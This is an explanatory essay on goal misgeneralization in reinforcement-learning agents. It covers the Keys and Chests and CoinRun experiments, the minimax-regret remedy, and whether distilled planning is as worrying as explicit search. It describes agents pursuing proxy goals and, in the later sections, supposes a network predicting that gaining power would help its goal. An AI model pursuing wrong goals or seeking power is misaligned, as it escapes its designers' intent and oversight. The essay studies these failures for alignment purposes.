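Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a task that gives keys the same role in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The agent moves through randomly generated mazes, collecting keys and opening chests. Each chest uses up one key, and only opening chests earns reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key was worth collecting. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless.

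In the test mazes, the agent routinely collected all the keys before it opened the last chests, although the detours only delayed its reward. The top right corner of the screen shows pictures of the keys the agent already holds. Occasionally the agent spent the rest of an episode trying to reach these pictures instead of opening the remaining chests.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but uses them to pursue something other than the reward it was trained on. They suggest that the agent learned to value keys because collecting them was a less sparse goal than opening chests and correlated with reward in training.

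This agent was a feed-forward network trained by a model-free method, and it acted directly from its cached policy without any search. The experiment therefore illustrates a search depth of zero and does not test whether a short search would have made the same mistake. The network may still have looked ahead internally, since Bush and colleagues found plans in a feed-forward Sokoban network, but the evidence from Keys and Chests is only behavioural.

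Another of their experiments suggests that adding search could change which wrong goal an agent pursues. In the game CoinRun, the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin, which in training always lay beside a wall at the right-hand end of the level. After training, the agent's value estimate was highest beside the wall and did not clearly depend on whether a coin was visible. The researchers then made the wall passable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it followed its cached policy and kept moving right through it, even though its cached value estimate was higher at the wall. A planner that relied on those values might have stopped there, so a change in the search budget could look like a change of goal.

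### How much training it takes to separate the goals

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, rebuilt Keys and Chests to find out how many training levels must distinguish keys from chests before an agent learns the right goal. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and a varying share had 10 keys and 3 chests. With standard training, the agent kept overvaluing keys until the levels with more keys than chests made up about 10% of the total. In a simpler maze, where a mouse had to find cheese that usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough. Langosco and colleagues had found that moving the coin in 2% of levels greatly improved results in CoinRun.

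The theory behind these thresholds resembles the decision rule for planning. Training leaves a mistake uncorrected when its probability multiplied by the return it loses is too small, much as an agent doesn't check a cached action when p × G is smaller than c. Suppose the levels that distinguish the goals make up a share α of training, and pursuing the wrong goal loses at most 1 on each of them and nothing on other levels. The average loss is then at most α. If α is 0.01 and training stops within 0.02 of the best possible return, an agent with the wrong goal can still count as fully trained.

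Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a remedy that makes such levels more frequent. During training, an automatic process selects levels with high regret, where the agent's return falls far short of the best possible. An agent that wastes time on keys has high regret on levels with few chests, so it gets more of these levels. When the researchers calculated the best possible return exactly, their most flexible method worked at every nonzero share of these levels they tested, down to one in 100,000.

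Training programs usually have to estimate the best possible return from the agent's own attempts. In Keys and Chests, using this estimate made the same method perform worse than standard training. Chests are rare in the levels that matter, so the agent seldom gets a high return there by chance, and the estimated regret is too low.

### Two readings for AI alignment

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. The evidence on cached values and planning supports two expectations about how trained agents might fail.

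On one reading, agents rely mostly on stored heuristics. Whatever regularly led to reward in training acquires value, and it keeps that value after it stops being useful. An agent trained where gathering resources nearly always helped might keep gathering them when it has no use for them, as the agent with surplus keys did. Langosco and colleagues argue that this can be more dangerous than incompetence, because the agent uses its abilities to pursue the wrong goal.

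The other reading starts from Sokoban, where the DRC works out new routes on each level and abandons those that lead to dead ends, although nobody built a planner into it. If more capable networks do the same, they may drop a means as soon as it stops serving their goal. The danger would then be a flexible agent with a wrong goal, which it could achieve in ways that never came up in training. Taufeeque and colleagues' description of the DRC as a mesa-optimizer encourages this reading.

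The two readings are compatible, because an agent can adapt its routes while what it values stays fixed. The Keys and Chests agent found its way through unfamiliar mazes to keys it didn't need. The DRC computes new routes to the targets, but the value of a box on a target was the same in training and in every test. The DRC experiments therefore show that the network can adapt how it reaches a fixed goal, but not whether it would stop valuing something that had become useless.

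The Cutoff levels come closest to testing this. Thinking steps usually kept the agent from making the tempting push that blocks the corridor, which shows that more computation can correct a stored preference. In the "forgotten" puzzles, however, an earlier layer of Leela's chess network ranked the correct move first by looking ahead, and the last layers overrode it with a stored preference.

These experiments measured rewards, or plans within a single game, but not stable goals. Both alignment readings concern what an agent pursues across different situations, including when its usual methods fail. The CoinRun agent is a reason not to assume that a stable goal exists, since its policy and value estimates favoured different places.

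A more direct test would be to train a DRC on mazes with many chests, then give it thinking steps in mazes with many keys. If it collected fewer surplus keys after these steps, it would probably be computing the value of keys from their use. If it still collected them all, even though its decoded plans improved in other ways, the value of keys would more likely be fixed in its weights. The same experiment with MuZero could vary the search depth and replace the learned model with the real game.

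### Is distilled planning as worrying?

*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, distinguishes two kinds of optimizer. A direct optimizer chooses an action by working out which option scores highest on some objective, while an amortised optimizer uses a learned mapping from situations to solutions. In these terms, MuZero's search is direct and its cached policy is amortised, even though the policy was learned from the search.

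Participants in alignment forums disagree about whether planning that has been distilled into a policy is as worrying as explicit planning. Some consider it less worrying, because an explicit planner can improve its decisions without further training if its operator gives it more time, and it may then find strategies that nobody has seen it use. A feed-forward policy gives the same answer however long it has, and its number of layers limits how many steps of reasoning it can perform.

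Others reply that the danger comes from predicting consequences, wherever in the system this happens. A network could simulate outcomes in a single pass and predict that gaining power would help achieve its goal. Jones also found in Hex that longer training can replace search, so removing the planner doesn't necessarily make the agent less capable.

The first group is right that explicit search is easier to scale up. Braun's frozen chess network kept improving with longer searches, while the DRC soon stopped benefiting from extra thinking steps. But a network with a fixed number of layers can still look ahead, as Jenner and colleagues found in Leela's network.

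Two agents that play a familiar game equally well may respond differently when it changes. In the empty-chest example, an agent that searches six steps ahead with a correct model immediately stops going for the key, but one that searches less far does not. A policy distilled from the six-step search while the chests were full would still go for the key, unless the network could observe the empty chest and had learned to take it into account. Explicit planning is therefore more worrying if the main fear is an agent that adapts quickly in pursuit of a wrong goal, while distilled planning is more worrying if the main fear is an agent that keeps pursuing something useless or harmful.
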